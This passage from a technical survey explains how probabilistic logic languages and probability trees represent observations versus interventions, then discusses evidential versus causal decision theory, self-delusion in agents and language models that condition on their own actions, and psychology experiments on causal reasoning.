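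Adding a fact can introduce worlds that the program had excluded. Baral and colleagues describe a robot that normally enters the room it heads for. If it malfunctions, it enters that room with probability 1/2 and each of two others with probability 1/4. Before a malfunction is added, the probability that the robot enters the intended room is 1. Adding the malfunction as a fact lowers this to 1/2, whereas conditioning cannot lower a probability of 1. Adding the malfunction as an observation would leave no worlds, because no rule in the program makes the robot break.

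### Setting a value that a rule determines

In the program with two baits, a rule determines whether the rat dies, so a do statement has no random choice to switch off. P-log's syntax still allows do(q), because a programmer can apply do to any attribute. One of the paper's examples applies it to an attribute that is not random.

That example concerns a squirrel that is 80% sure it hid its acorns in patch 1 and has a 20% chance per day of finding them if it looks in the right patch. The program records the decision to look in patch 1 as a do statement, which leaves the 80% unchanged. It records the failure to find anything as an obs statement, which lowers the probability to 0.64 / 0.84, or about 76%. But no rule determines where the squirrel looks, so nothing in the program conflicts with the action.

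The baits do produce a conflict. Working through the translation gives these results:

| Statement added | Worlds that remain | Probability of the deadly bait |
|---|---|---|
| obs(q): someone finds the rat dead | Deadly bait | 1 |
| do(q): someone kills the rat | Both | 1/2 |
| obs(¬q): someone finds the rat alive | Harmless bait | 0 |
| do(¬q): someone saves the rat | Harmless bait | 0 |

The last row is wrong for an intervention, because giving a rat an antidote should not make anyone sure that it ate the harmless bait. But do(¬q) leaves the rule q ← p = y₁ in place, so the world with the deadly bait contains both q and ¬q, and the contradiction eliminates it, just as observing ¬q would.

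A Russian roulette program in the same paper has the same weakness. A player pulls the triggers of two six-chamber guns, each loaded with one bullet, and a rule makes the player dead if either gun fires. The probability of death is 11/36. Observing the death raises the probability that the first gun fired from 1/6 to 6/11, and do(dead) correctly leaves it at 1/6. But do(¬dead) lowers it to 0, which wrongly treats rescuing the player as evidence that neither gun fired.

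A programmer can avoid the problem by declaring death random and giving it a causal probability of 1 after the deadly bait and 0 after the harmless one. P-log permits probabilities of 0 and 1, and a do statement can then switch off the random choice. Both programs describe the same distribution before anyone intervenes, so the difference between them appears only under an intervention, such as keeping the rat alive.

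### Deleting the rules

ProbLog, another language that combines logic with probability, handles both directions in the same way. A ProbLog program for the rat has three lines:

- 0.4 :: arsenic
- 0.8 :: death ← arsenic
- 0.01 :: death ← ¬arsenic

The number in front of a rule is the probability that its cause produces its effect. Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, give the standard definition of an intervention on an *atom*, a basic statement such as "death". The intervention deletes every rule with the atom in its head and, to make the atom true, adds it as a fact. Deletion alone makes the atom false, because ProbLog treats an atom as false if nothing produces it.

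Shooting the rat and saving it therefore both delete the last two lines, but shooting it also adds death as a fact. The probability of arsenic is 0.4 in both cases. Deleting the lines makes no difference when someone kills the rat, because a rule that produces death is redundant once death is a fact. It matters only when someone prevents the death, which is when the rules that P-log keeps cause problems.

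In CP-logic, which Vennekens, Denecker and Bruynooghe (2009), in *CP-logic*, designed to express probabilistic causal laws, an intervention can be more selective. Their example is a kidney tumour that can kill a patient in two ways:

- The tumour causes kidney failure with probability 0.1, and kidney failure causes death with probability 0.9.
- The tumour spreads to the brain with probability 0.1, and a brain tumour causes death with probability 0.5.

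The patient's chance of dying is 1 − 0.91 × 0.95, or about 0.14. Dialysis keeps a patient with kidney failure alive, so it removes the law that kidney failure causes death and leaves the other three. The chance of dying falls to 0.05. If dialysis kills one patient in a hundred, adding a law for that raises the chance to about 0.06.

Setting "death" to false with Pearl's operator would also stop the brain tumour from causing death. Vennekens and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can give the same result as CP-logic if it includes an extra variable, such as toxins in the blood, between kidney failure and death. The advantage of CP-logic is that nobody has to think of that variable in advance.

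An intervention can also replace one law with another. Vennekens and colleagues illustrate this with two simplified accounts of why the University of California, Berkeley, had a lower graduate acceptance rate for women than for men. Both accounts give acceptance rates of 51% for men and 36% for women. In one, each department treats men and women alike, but women apply more often to literature, which rejects more people. In the other, both departments favour men. One could tell the accounts apart by replacing the laws about where people apply with a coin flip.

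| | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both accounts, before the change | 51% | 36% |
| Coin flip, departments treat applicants alike | 45% | 45% |
| Coin flip, departments favour men | 55% | 35% |

(In the account where departments favour men, the printed probabilities that a man applies to engineering and to literature are 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to more than one. Values of 0.1 and 0.9 would give the stated 51%.)

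Some causal laws list several alternative effects, so deleting such a law to prevent one effect would also prevent the others. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (2014) therefore removes only the unwanted effect from the law. *Negation in the Head of CP-logic Rules* (2013) instead allows laws whose effect is that something does not happen. Adding such a law can block the laws that would otherwise make it happen, without editing them. As in P-log, one intervenes by adding a line, but here an intervention that makes something false does not produce a contradiction.

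### When causes form a cycle

Causal laws can form a cycle. In a CP-logic example from Vennekens and colleagues, pneumonia causes angina with probability 0.2, and angina causes pneumonia with probability 0.3. A patient has neither illness unless something outside the cycle causes one of them. Giving a healthy patient pneumonia raises the probability of angina to 0.2, and giving them angina raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.3. The proof that intervening on an effect does not change the probability of its causes does not apply here, because each illness is also an effect of the other.

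Cycles that involve negation are harder to interpret. Suppose Anna and Kilian are having tea when the doorbell rings, and each will answer the door if the other does not. Vennekens and colleagues define the meaning of causal laws by the order in which events could unfold. These two laws give no order, so the situation has no meaning in CP-logic.

Kilian Rückschloß and Felix Weitkämper instead treat causal rules as explanations and leave time out. In *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025), they apply this idea to programs without probabilities. A world is acceptable if every cause in it has its effect, and if everything true in it has an explanation that starts from premises outside the program. The acceptable worlds are exactly the program's answer sets. The doorbell example has two answer sets, one in which Anna answers because Kilian does not, and one in which Kilian answers because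 Anna does not.

The idea that explanations must follow the causal order comes from an earlier paper, *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025), which takes it from Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why. One can correctly infer from planets' lack of twinkling that they are near, but their nearness explains the lack of twinkling, not the reverse. Likewise, finding a rat dead gives good grounds for inferring that it ate arsenic, but does not explain why it did. Eelink and colleagues argue that predicting the results of interventions requires knowing why.

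In a second paper, *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026) add probabilities and find that a common way of assigning them fails with negative cycles. In their example, two children, Martina and Lukas, ring the bell. Anna hears it with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, independently. Whoever hears it answers the door unless the other does. If Anna answers, she gives the children a bar of chocolate, which each child eats if the other does not. If Kilian answers, they get nothing.

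Both adults hear the bell with probability 1/2. Three worlds are then possible:

- Kilian answers.
- Anna answers and Martina eats the chocolate.
- Anna answers and Lukas eats the chocolate.

If these worlds are equally likely, Anna answers the door in two thirds of them, which contributes 1/3 to her probability of answering. Adding the 1/6 chance that only she hears the bell gives 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Suppose Martina decides not to eat chocolate. Deleting her rule leaves only two worlds in which both adults hear the bell, and Anna's probability of answering falls to 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. Martina's decision has changed the probability that Anna opened the door, although eating chocolate is an effect of who opened it, not a cause.

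The mistake comes from splitting probability equally among possible worlds. Anna's answering leads to two worlds and Kilian's to only one, so the split favours Anna. Rückschloß and Weitkämper correct this by assigning probabilities in causal order. They treat each cycle as a single unit and determine first who hears the bell, then who answers, and then who eats. Anna's probability of answering is then 5/12 whether or not Martina wants chocolate. They also prove in general that effects can no longer influence beliefs about their causes in this way.

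Rückschloß and Weitkämper call the equal split "the P-log semantics", but Baral and colleagues defined P-log slightly differently. Under their definition, each of the three worlds would keep the full weight of 1/2, and the weights would be rescaled only once, across all worlds. Anna would then answer with probability 8/13, and with probability 4/9 after Martina's decision, so the original definition does worse. However, the probability that Anna hears the bell would be 11/13 instead of the stated 2/3. The program therefore fails the coherence test, and the theorems about P-log do not apply to it. Baral and colleagues would regard it as badly formed, while Rückschloß and Weitkämper give it a sensible meaning.

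Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that their semantics and P-log's agree for every *stratified* ProbLog program, including the one for the rat. A program is stratified if no cycle passes through a negation. Each outcome of the random facts then produces exactly one world, so the outcome's probability doesn't have to be divided among several worlds.

### Programs learned from data

All these methods take the direction of the rules as given. A ProbLog program learned from records may match the distribution but reverse a rule, since the rat's four probabilities fit "death ← arsenic" and "arsenic ← death" equally well. Wurm and colleagues ask when a learned program still reliably predicts interventions.

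Their answer has two conditions: the program's graph must account for every independence in the distribution, and those independences must fix the direction of every arrow. Any other program that has the same distribution and meets the first condition then has the same graph and predicts the same result for every intervention. The two-variable rat program fails the second condition because nothing fixes the direction of its arrow. If the records also showed which rats someone shot, that shootings were independent of diet, and that the shots sometimes failed to kill, death would have two independent causes, and that pattern would fix the direction of both arrows.

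Wurm and colleagues exclude rules with probability 1, which can create independences that the graph does not show, so the bullet has to fail sometimes. Their result compares only programs with the same variables, so it cannot rule out an unrecorded common cause.

General rules can supply more information than single cases. If the same rule relates smoke to fire in a bonfire, a house and a cigarette, then evidence that establishes the causal direction in one case establishes it in the others. Wurm and colleagues add such symmetries to the usual methods for determining which way causal arrows point.

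### Probability trees

CP-logic's causal laws compactly describe *probability trees*, diagrams that branch wherever something is decided. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) works with the trees directly. The rat's tree first branches on whether it eats arsenic, and each branch then divides into death and survival.

To condition on death, the probability-tree algorithm removes the paths that end in survival and rescales the remaining probabilities across the whole tree. To intervene to bring about death, it finds the nodes where the next step could rule death out and changes only the transition probabilities out of those nodes.

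| Transition | Original | Someone finds the rat dead | Someone kills the rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to arsenic | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| Start to no arsenic | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Arsenic to death | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| No arsenic to death | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Conditioning on the rat's death and intervening to cause it both make death certain. Conditioning also changes the probabilities of the earlier branches, because death is unlikely without arsenic. Intervening changes nothing before the point where the rat lives or dies.

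Both algorithms receive the same description of the event and differ only in how they use it, which is consistent with Sargsyan's machine-checked proof. Sargsyan also criticises Mahadevan's account of an intervention as a smaller model inside the original one. A smaller model that keeps only the cases where X already has the chosen value describes conditioning, whereas an intervention also keeps the other cases and changes how X gets its value.

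The order of observing and intervening matters in a probability tree. If someone finds the rat dead and then shoots it, the probability of arsenic is 0.98, since the shot changes nothing. If someone shoots the rat and then sees that it is dead, the probability is 0.4. In another example from Genewein and colleagues, one order gives 5/8 and the other 3/5. P-log cannot express this difference with a single attribute for death, because the order of the lines in a program doesn't matter.

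Trees also define some interventions that are hard to define on a graph, such as making it true that the rat either eats arsenic or dies. If the rat eats arsenic, the statement is already true, so nothing changes. If it does not, the algorithm makes death certain. The probability of arsenic stays at 0.4, and the probability of death becomes 0.32 + 0.6 = 0.92. The order of events in the tree determines how the algorithm makes the statement true. If death came before arsenic in the tree, the same intervention would feed arsenic to the rats that were going to live.

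A tree can contain different causal directions in different branches. For the two lights whose controlling light is unknown, the first branching can decide whether green controls red or red controls green. The same tree gives the 3/5 found earlier for switching green on and then seeing red lit. A single causal graph cannot represent both directions this way, because its arrows are the same in every case.

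However, the tree and the structural equations give different counterfactual probabilities. For a rat that lived through the day, the structural equations gave a probability of about 0.70 that arsenic would have killed it. The tree gives 0.8, because Genewein and colleagues keep only what the evidence shows about events before the intervention and discard what it shows about later ones. To give 0.70, the tree must start with the rat's constitution.

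Without this change, the ProbLog program gives about 0.7 because it treats the chance in each rule as settled beforehand. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) applies Pearl's account of counterfactuals to ProbLog. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) shows that such a treatment is equivalent to CP-logic's.

The main drawback of trees is their size. A tree for twenty yes-or-no variables can have about a million complete paths, and the algorithms do not use independence between variables to reduce the computation. Trees also lack a counterpart of the do-calculus, so Genewein and colleagues offer no general way to tell whether the result of an intervention could be worked out from observations alone.

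| System | Observing the death | Causing the death | What it can express more directly than the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-log | Add obs(death) | Add do(death) | Random choices whose options depend on rules, such as the doors Monty Hall may open |
| CP-logic | Condition on death | Remove, replace or add causal laws | Blocking one cause of death while the others still operate |
| ProbLog | Condition on death | Delete the rules for death and add death as a fact | Interventions where causes form a cycle through negation, using the 2026 semantics |
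| Probability trees | Remove the paths to survival and rescale the whole tree | Change only the transitions that lead to death or survival | Causal directions that vary between branches, and interventions on "arsenic or death" |

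## Whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence

In all of these languages, the user decides whether an event counts as an observation or an intervention. This is hard when the event is the user's own choice, because choices have causes too. If a farmer shoots mainly sick-looking rats, a bystander should take the shot as evidence of poison. It is less clear what people should infer from their own decisions, and philosophers have argued about it for half a century.

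### The smoking gene

Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that it goes with lung cancer only because one gene promotes both. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls this story "Big Tobacco's Dream". Some invented numbers make it definite:

- 20% of people carry the gene;
- 80% of carriers smoke, and 20% of everyone else;
- 50% of carriers get cancer, and 5% of everyone else, whether or not they smoke.

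Of every 100 people, 16 smoke and carry the gene, and 16 smoke but don't carry it. Seeing a stranger smoke therefore raises the probability that they carry the gene from 0.2 to 0.5, and their risk of cancer to 0.275. Making a randomly chosen person smoke leaves the probability of the gene at 0.2 and the risk of cancer at 0.14.

| | Probability of the gene | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the person smoke | 0.5 | 0.275 |
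| Someone sees the person abstain | 0.06 | 0.076 |
| Someone makes the person smoke or abstain | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Now imagine a person who knows all this, would enjoy smoking, and is deciding whether to start. *Evidential decision theory* values an act by averaging over its possible outcomes, each weighted by P(outcome | act). *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act would bring about, so in a causal model the weights are P(outcome | do(act)). If the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer costs 100, the two theories give these values:

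| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 1 − 27.5 = −26.5 | −7.6 |
| Causal | 1 − 14 = −13 | −14 |

An evidential decision theorist who uses these figures abstains, and would smoke only if the pleasure were worth at least about a fifth of the harm of cancer. A causal decision theorist smokes no matter how small the pleasure is. The argument for smoking is that it makes people better off by 1 whether or not they have the gene.

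Arguments of this form, called *dominance* arguments, work only if the act does not affect which case the person is in. Schwarz's lecture notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describe a student who reasons that she will either pass an exam or fail it, and that not studying is more fun in either case, so she should not study. She ignores the fact that studying affects whether she passes. The argument for smoking avoids this mistake because smoking does not affect whether a person has the gene.

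### Newcomb's problem

The case for evidential decision theory is stronger in Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. A person may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever choice people make.

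People who take one box get 900,000 dollars on average, and people who take both get 101,000. Evidential decision theorists take one box. They point out that people who reason as they do usually end up rich, and that everyone could predict this beforehand. They would give the same advice for any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theorists take both boxes. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and in either case taking both yields 1,000 dollars more. A friend who could see inside the closed box would always advise taking both. Causal decision theorists grant that people who take one box tend to end up richer, but say this is only because the predictor had already put the money in those people's closed boxes.

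The causal structure is the same as with the gene. The person's disposition causes both the prediction and the choice, so the choice is evidence about the money without affecting it. In another version, a twin replaces the predictor. Two people who think exactly alike must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each person gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but cooperating is excellent evidence that the other will cooperate too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation here "auspicious but not efficacious".

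### Choices as interventions

Meek and Glymour thought evidential and causal decision theorists differed over whether an agent should condition on the act or on an intervention that produces it. Stern applies this idea to the smoking gene by adding an intervention variable for smoking. Conditioning on that variable leaves the probability of the gene at 0.2 and the risk of cancer at 0.14. The agent can then follow the evidential rule, choosing whatever would be the best news, and still smoke.

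Stern uses the same graphs to describe a case in which an evidential theorist would take up smoking because it is evidence against having a gene for lung cancer. On Muggsy's planet, one gene causes shortness and a taste for smoking, and another causes shortness and lung cancer. Muggsy is short and would dislike smoking, which is harmless there. Suppose each gene independently affects one person in ten, only carriers are short, and 80% of people with the smoking gene smoke, against 20% of others. Among short people, 27% of smokers have the cancer gene but 80% of non-smokers do, because non-smokers are more likely to lack the smoking gene, and short people who lack it must have the cancer gene. If Muggsy treats his choice as an intervention, his probability of having the cancer gene is 53% whether or not he smokes, so he has no reason to smoke.

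Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended the proposal to agents who consult crystal balls or meet time travellers, but it runs into trouble in these cases. Suppose a reliable crystal ball shows a person that they will smoke. Smoking is a common effect of the gene and the intervention, so learning of it makes the two dependent. The probability that the person has the gene is 0.2 if an intervention makes them smoke and 0.5 if the ordinary causes do. Intervening then looks like good news about the gene, even though it can't affect whether the person has it. Stern calls such choices "exotic" and argues that interventionists need a different way of updating on evidence about what the agent will do.

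### When the choice has causes of its own

The obvious reply to Meek and Glymour is that a real choice may not be an intervention. Schwarz imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which a person's makeup fully determines the choice, and the predictor errs only because its view of that makeup is imperfect. Nothing outside the person then sets the choice, but the person still has to decide. The same is true of a robot whose program determines everything it does.

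Adding some randomness does not help much. Suppose electrical fluctuations in a person's muscles sometimes make them take one box regardless of their disposition. These fluctuations meet the technical definition of an intervention, but the person does not control them, so it would be odd to base a choice on what would be likely if one occurred.

People may also be unsure whether they are intervening. Stern argues that the most natural way to extend Meek and Glymour's account to such people fails, even though one might expect someone who is half sure to use a cancer risk between 0.14 and 0.275. In *The Chances of Choices*, he also points out that Meek and Glymour's argument relies on an axiom about objective probabilities, which does not by itself determine what an agent should believe. The earlier example with two kinds of barn depended on this difference between objective probabilities and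 rational belief.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, proposed a formula that avoids this last difficulty by adapting David Lewis's version of causal decision theory:

value of A = Σ P(K) × Σ P(O | do(A), K) × V(O)

The first sum is over the causal models K that the agent thinks possible, the second is over the outcomes O, and V(O) is the value of an outcome. The weights P(K) do not depend on the act A, so an act can't gain expected value by being evidence for a model in which outcomes are good.

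Schwarz replied that the formula no longer needs do(A). We could treat "has the gene" and "lacks the gene" as two models with weights 0.2 and 0.8. Within each, the risk of cancer is the same for smokers and non-smokers, so ordinary conditioning gives 0.14. Likewise, using one model with a full box and another with an empty one is enough to favor taking both boxes. In a later post, *IDT again*, Schwarz wrote that Stern had persuaded him that "things are not so easy". Even if the shortcut works, it relies on causal knowledge, because someone has to know that the gene should be held fixed and that passing the exam should not.

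### What agents know about their own motives

Evidential decision theorists can recommend smoking without mentioning interventions. Presumably the gene makes people smoke by making them want to, and a person can notice this desire before acting on it. Once they have noticed it, smoking gives them no further evidence of the gene. The Alignment Forum's *Evidential Decision Theory* calls the felt desire a "tickle" and the argument the *tickle defence*.

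Suppose the gene affects smoking only through a craving, which 87.5% of carriers and 12.5% of non-carriers feel. The smoking rate is 90% among people who feel the craving and 10% among those who don't. These figures reproduce the original smoking rates of 80% for carriers and 20% for non-carriers.

| What the person notices | Risk if they smoke | Risk if they abstain |
|---|---|---|
| A craving | 0.34 | 0.34 |
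| No craving | 0.066 | 0.066 |

A craving indicates a higher risk, but abstaining doesn't lower that risk, so an evidential theorist who knows whether they have the craving will smoke if they enjoy it. Averaging the two rows, weighted by the 27.5% of people with a craving and the 72.5% without, gives 0.14, the risk under do(smoke).

The defence depends on the agent's self-knowledge. If the gene also weakens willpower, and people can't tell how much willpower they have until it is tested, then resisting a craving is still evidence of not having the gene. The defence is also less convincing in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may have anticipated the reasoning that leads to the person's choice. Even if the person knows their motives at the start, their choice may still be evidence of what was predicted.

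Huber offers a more general reconciliation. If intervening is a form of conditioning, then causal decision theory is evidential decision theory with all the evidence included. An agent knows that the act occurs and, often, that "she herself" brings it about by a hard intervention. Huber adds that the result then doesn't depend on how the agent divides up the possible states of the world, whereas the formulas of Lewis and Stern can give different advice for different divisions.

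But a choice is not always a hard intervention. Someone whose gene is steering them towards cigarettes does not set their smoking from outside, so they would be wrong to add the claim that they are making a hard intervention to their evidence. Huber's argument shows that a causal theorist need not ignore evidence, but it does not show that agents always have the evidence the argument requires.

### Can conditioning manage without causes?

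A medical example is a harder test of whether an evidential theorist can rely on conditional probabilities alone. Doctors give HIV patients up to two doses of a drug. They flip a coin to decide who gets the first dose, then check each patient's vital signs and give the second dose mainly to those who look ill. Some patients are frail, which affects both their vital signs and their survival, but nobody records their frailty.

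Suppose half the patients are frail. Without the drug, 80% of frail patients and 30% of the others die, and each dose lowers the risk by ten percentage points. All frail patients who missed the first dose have poor vital signs, as do half of the frail patients who received it, but no other patients do. Doctors give the second dose to 90% of patients with poor signs and to 10% of the rest. One could calculate the death rate from the records in three ways.

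| Calculation | Both doses | Neither dose |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the doses | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Average over vital signs in their overall proportions | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Average over vital signs as they are after the given first dose | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Conditioning makes the drug look deadly, because most patients who got both doses were frail. Averaging over vital signs is the method that worked for sex in the example of Simpson's paradox, but here it hides half of the benefit. The first dose improves vital signs, and using the overall proportions ignores that effect. The last row is correct. It comes from the truncated factorisation, where a₀ and a₁ are the two doses and v the vital signs:

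P(death | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ P(death | a₀, v, a₁) × P(v | a₀)

Critics conclude that a doctor who follows evidential decision theory would withhold a drug that saves lives. Its defenders answer that the doctor shouldn't take the relevant probability straight from the records. The doctor needs the chance of death given that this doctor treats this patient, and a raw count is a poor guide to that because it includes patients who differ in relevant ways. By the time of the second dose, the doctor has seen the vital signs. Past doctors used no other information about the patient's health to choose that dose, so among patients with the same signs and the same first dose, conditioning on the second dose gives its true effect. When deciding on the first dose, the doctor can work out what vital signs to expect and what second dose they will give in response. This reproduces the last row of the table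 without a do-operator.

The defence's arithmetic is correct, but choosing which rates apply to the new patient still requires causal knowledge. The doctor has to know that frailty affected past treatment only through vital signs, and that the first dose affects those signs. A critic can fairly call this causal decision theory under another name. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) start instead with models that only map actions to probabilities of outcomes, and ask what symmetries between cases would justify treating an action as an intervention.

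The two theories agree about the example once the doctor has the right probabilities, so it can't be used to choose between them. They still disagree about Newcomb's problem, where the hidden cause affects the decision-maker's own choice and not just the choices in the records.

### Agents that learn from their own actions

A machine that learns as it acts faces this question at every step. Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, argues that such an agent has to mark its actions and its observations differently, because they should change its beliefs in different ways. Ortega and Braun write that an agent can be surprised by what it observes but not by what it has chosen to do.

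*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how an agent can go wrong by treating its own choice as evidence. One of two boxes holds a prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a program learns to predict the expert. If the program sees the expert open box 1, it should be certain that the prize is there. Now the program has to choose for itself without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain of winning, whichever box it picked. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability it assigns to winning stays at 1/2.

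Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a *self-delusion*, and it can persist even after the program sees the results of its actions. Their next example has five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the program, imitating the expert, plays machine 3 and loses. Taking its own choice as evidence multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by six, while the loss divides them by only three, so the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.33. If the program ignores the choice and counts only the loss, the probability falls to 0.08.

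They ran each method three times for 20 rounds. In one run, the program that conditioned on its own choices played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another it mostly played machine 2, and in the remaining run it settled on machine 1. The program that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines early on, and in all three runs it played machine 1 in at least four of the last five rounds.

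Language models face the same problem because they generate text by predicting what a writer would put next, then treat their own output as part of the text. The hidden variable is whatever the writer knew or intended. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked. They expect the problem to be negligible where other people's words or the surroundings already reveal the hidden facts.

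Their remedy is to let the model act during training, have it continue from its own action, and score it on the probability it gave to the action an expert would have taken. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the model's mistakes create, because a recording of an expert no longer applies once the model does something else. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) is more optimistic about the effort required, since a model can learn most of a task from recordings, and a little further training on the right distribution can then remove the delusion.

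Later studies found broadly similar behaviour in language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more errors when the preceding text contained their own earlier errors. Hiding all but the latest turns reduced the problem considerably, but asking the models to check their work did not fully solve it. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were no less susceptible, but letting models reason before answering removed the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers from earlier turns could mislead even models that had been confident of the right one. These results fit Ortega's account but do not confirm it, because a model's past errors, unlike its random choice of a box, may be genuine evidence that it is bad at the task.

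Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that agents should learn from their own actions. Standard theories of ideal learning machines place the agent outside the world it predicts, but in this framework the agent is part of that world and predicts its own actions along with everything else. If several agents are copies of one program, or have separately arrived at similar solutions, each one's choice is evidence of what the others will do. Two copies playing the twins' game would therefore cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that starts out favouring simple hypotheses will expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings, because a world of similar agents has a shorter description.

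*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that predicting actions and observations together in this way would fail.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The program picks a box at random, so its choice has no link to the prize's location, and it is a mistake to apply the link that held only for the expert's choices. An evidential theorist who understood the program would also leave the probability for the prize's location at 1/2. The twins' choices really are linked, since one program produces both. The old dispute remains about whether a real link should influence a choice when the link is not an effect of that choice.

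### Mistakes that feedback never corrects

An agent can treat all of its acts as interventions and still hold false beliefs about causes forever. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise without it. Each day the sun rises, as they expect. Skipping the ritual once would show them they are wrong, but they never skip it because they believe that doing so would stop the sun from rising.

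Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the act that looks best produces only results that the agent's beliefs already explain. They contrast it with the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras for the money, some escaped, and the number of snakes went up. The governor's theory was also wrong, but acting on it produced a result that showed the error.

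Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour eventually settles into a steady state if chance plays no part and the agent starts with a range of theories that includes the true one. The agent need not settle on the truth, since its experience can't distinguish between theories that differ only about acts it hasn't tried. If chance is involved, its behaviour may never settle. In their example, an agent believes that one of two options succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. Both actually succeed 50% of the time, so whichever option the agent sticks with comes to look like the worse one, and the agent keeps switching forever.

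More data can't help this agent, because none of the theories it considers is true. Halpern and colleagues suggest modelling agents who suspect they have overlooked something and who place some value on surprise. Such an agent might try an act that looks inferior just to see what happens, but mainly when its familiar options are poor, so the tribe, which is content with its sunrises, would have little reason to experiment.

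## Experiments with people, rats and language models

People can see, without using the truncated factorisation, that dipping a thermometer in hot tea does not give a child a fever. Psychologists have tested how far this ability extends in people who have never studied causal models, and whether rats share it.

### Supposing that an effect had not happened

In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, Sloman and Lagnado (2002) gave 238 students at the University of Texas short puzzles about causes. In one, A causes B and C, and B and C each cause D. The students read that D had definitely occurred, then said whether A would have occurred if B had not.

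Since nothing else in the puzzle could have led to D, A must have occurred. Students who treat the absence of B as an intervention cut the arrow from A to B and still believe that A occurred, while those who treat it as an observation should conclude that A did not occur, because A always causes B. In this version, 79% of students said that A would still have occurred. Only 36% said so when the puzzle used "if A then B" instead of "A causes B". In ordinary logic, if A implies B and B is false, A is false too. The word "causes" seems to have stopped many students from reasoning backwards from B to A. In a second puzzle, about a robot switched on by light beams, the difference was smaller (71% against 55%), perhaps because some students read its "if" sentences as describing physical causes.

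The phrase "if B had not occurred" leaves open why B was absent. A may have been absent too, in which case it would be right to backtrack from B to A. To test whether this ambiguity mattered, Sloman and Lagnado told 78 students at Brown University about rocketships in which component A causes component B to operate. Of those asked whether A would still operate if B were not operating, 68% said yes. Of those asked whether A would still operate if B were *prevented* from operating, 89% said yes. About a third of the first group therefore backtracked, but only about a tenth of the second, whose question described an intervention. Almost everyone in both groups said that B would stop if A did, so they had understood which component was the cause.

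An earlier comparison used longer puzzles and at most 20 students in each experiment. It found differences in the same direction, but they were small enough to be due to chance.

None of these questions described someone observing that the effect was absent. Sloman and Lagnado compared observing an effect's absence with preventing the effect in *Do We "Do"?* (2005), which Waldmann and Hagmayer summarise in *Seeing Versus Doing*. Participants read that A usually causes B and that B usually causes C, and then considered what would follow if B had not happened. They were more likely to infer that A had happened if someone had prevented B than if someone had observed that B was absent.

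### Predicting interventions from observations

In these puzzles, the researchers stated how the causes worked. Waldmann and Hagmayer, also in 2005, asked whether people could learn the strength of causes from records of cases in which nobody had intervened, and then predict the results of interventions. They ran four experiments with students at the University of Göttingen. The students first saw a causal graph, then studied records of 20 animals, and finally predicted how many of 20 new animals would have some property.

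The second experiment is the most revealing because all 48 students saw the same records. They read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half read that pixin is a common cause of sonin and xanthan, and the other half read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. In 16 of the 20 animals in the records, sonin and xanthan were either both high or both normal. As with the chain and the fork described earlier, no number of such records could show which graph was right.

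The table gives the average prediction of how many of 20 new animals would have high xanthan, with the correct answer in brackets.

| | Pixin is a common cause | Sonin → pixin → xanthan |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observes high sonin | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| Someone observes normal sonin | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| Someone raises sonin | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| Someone lowers sonin | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

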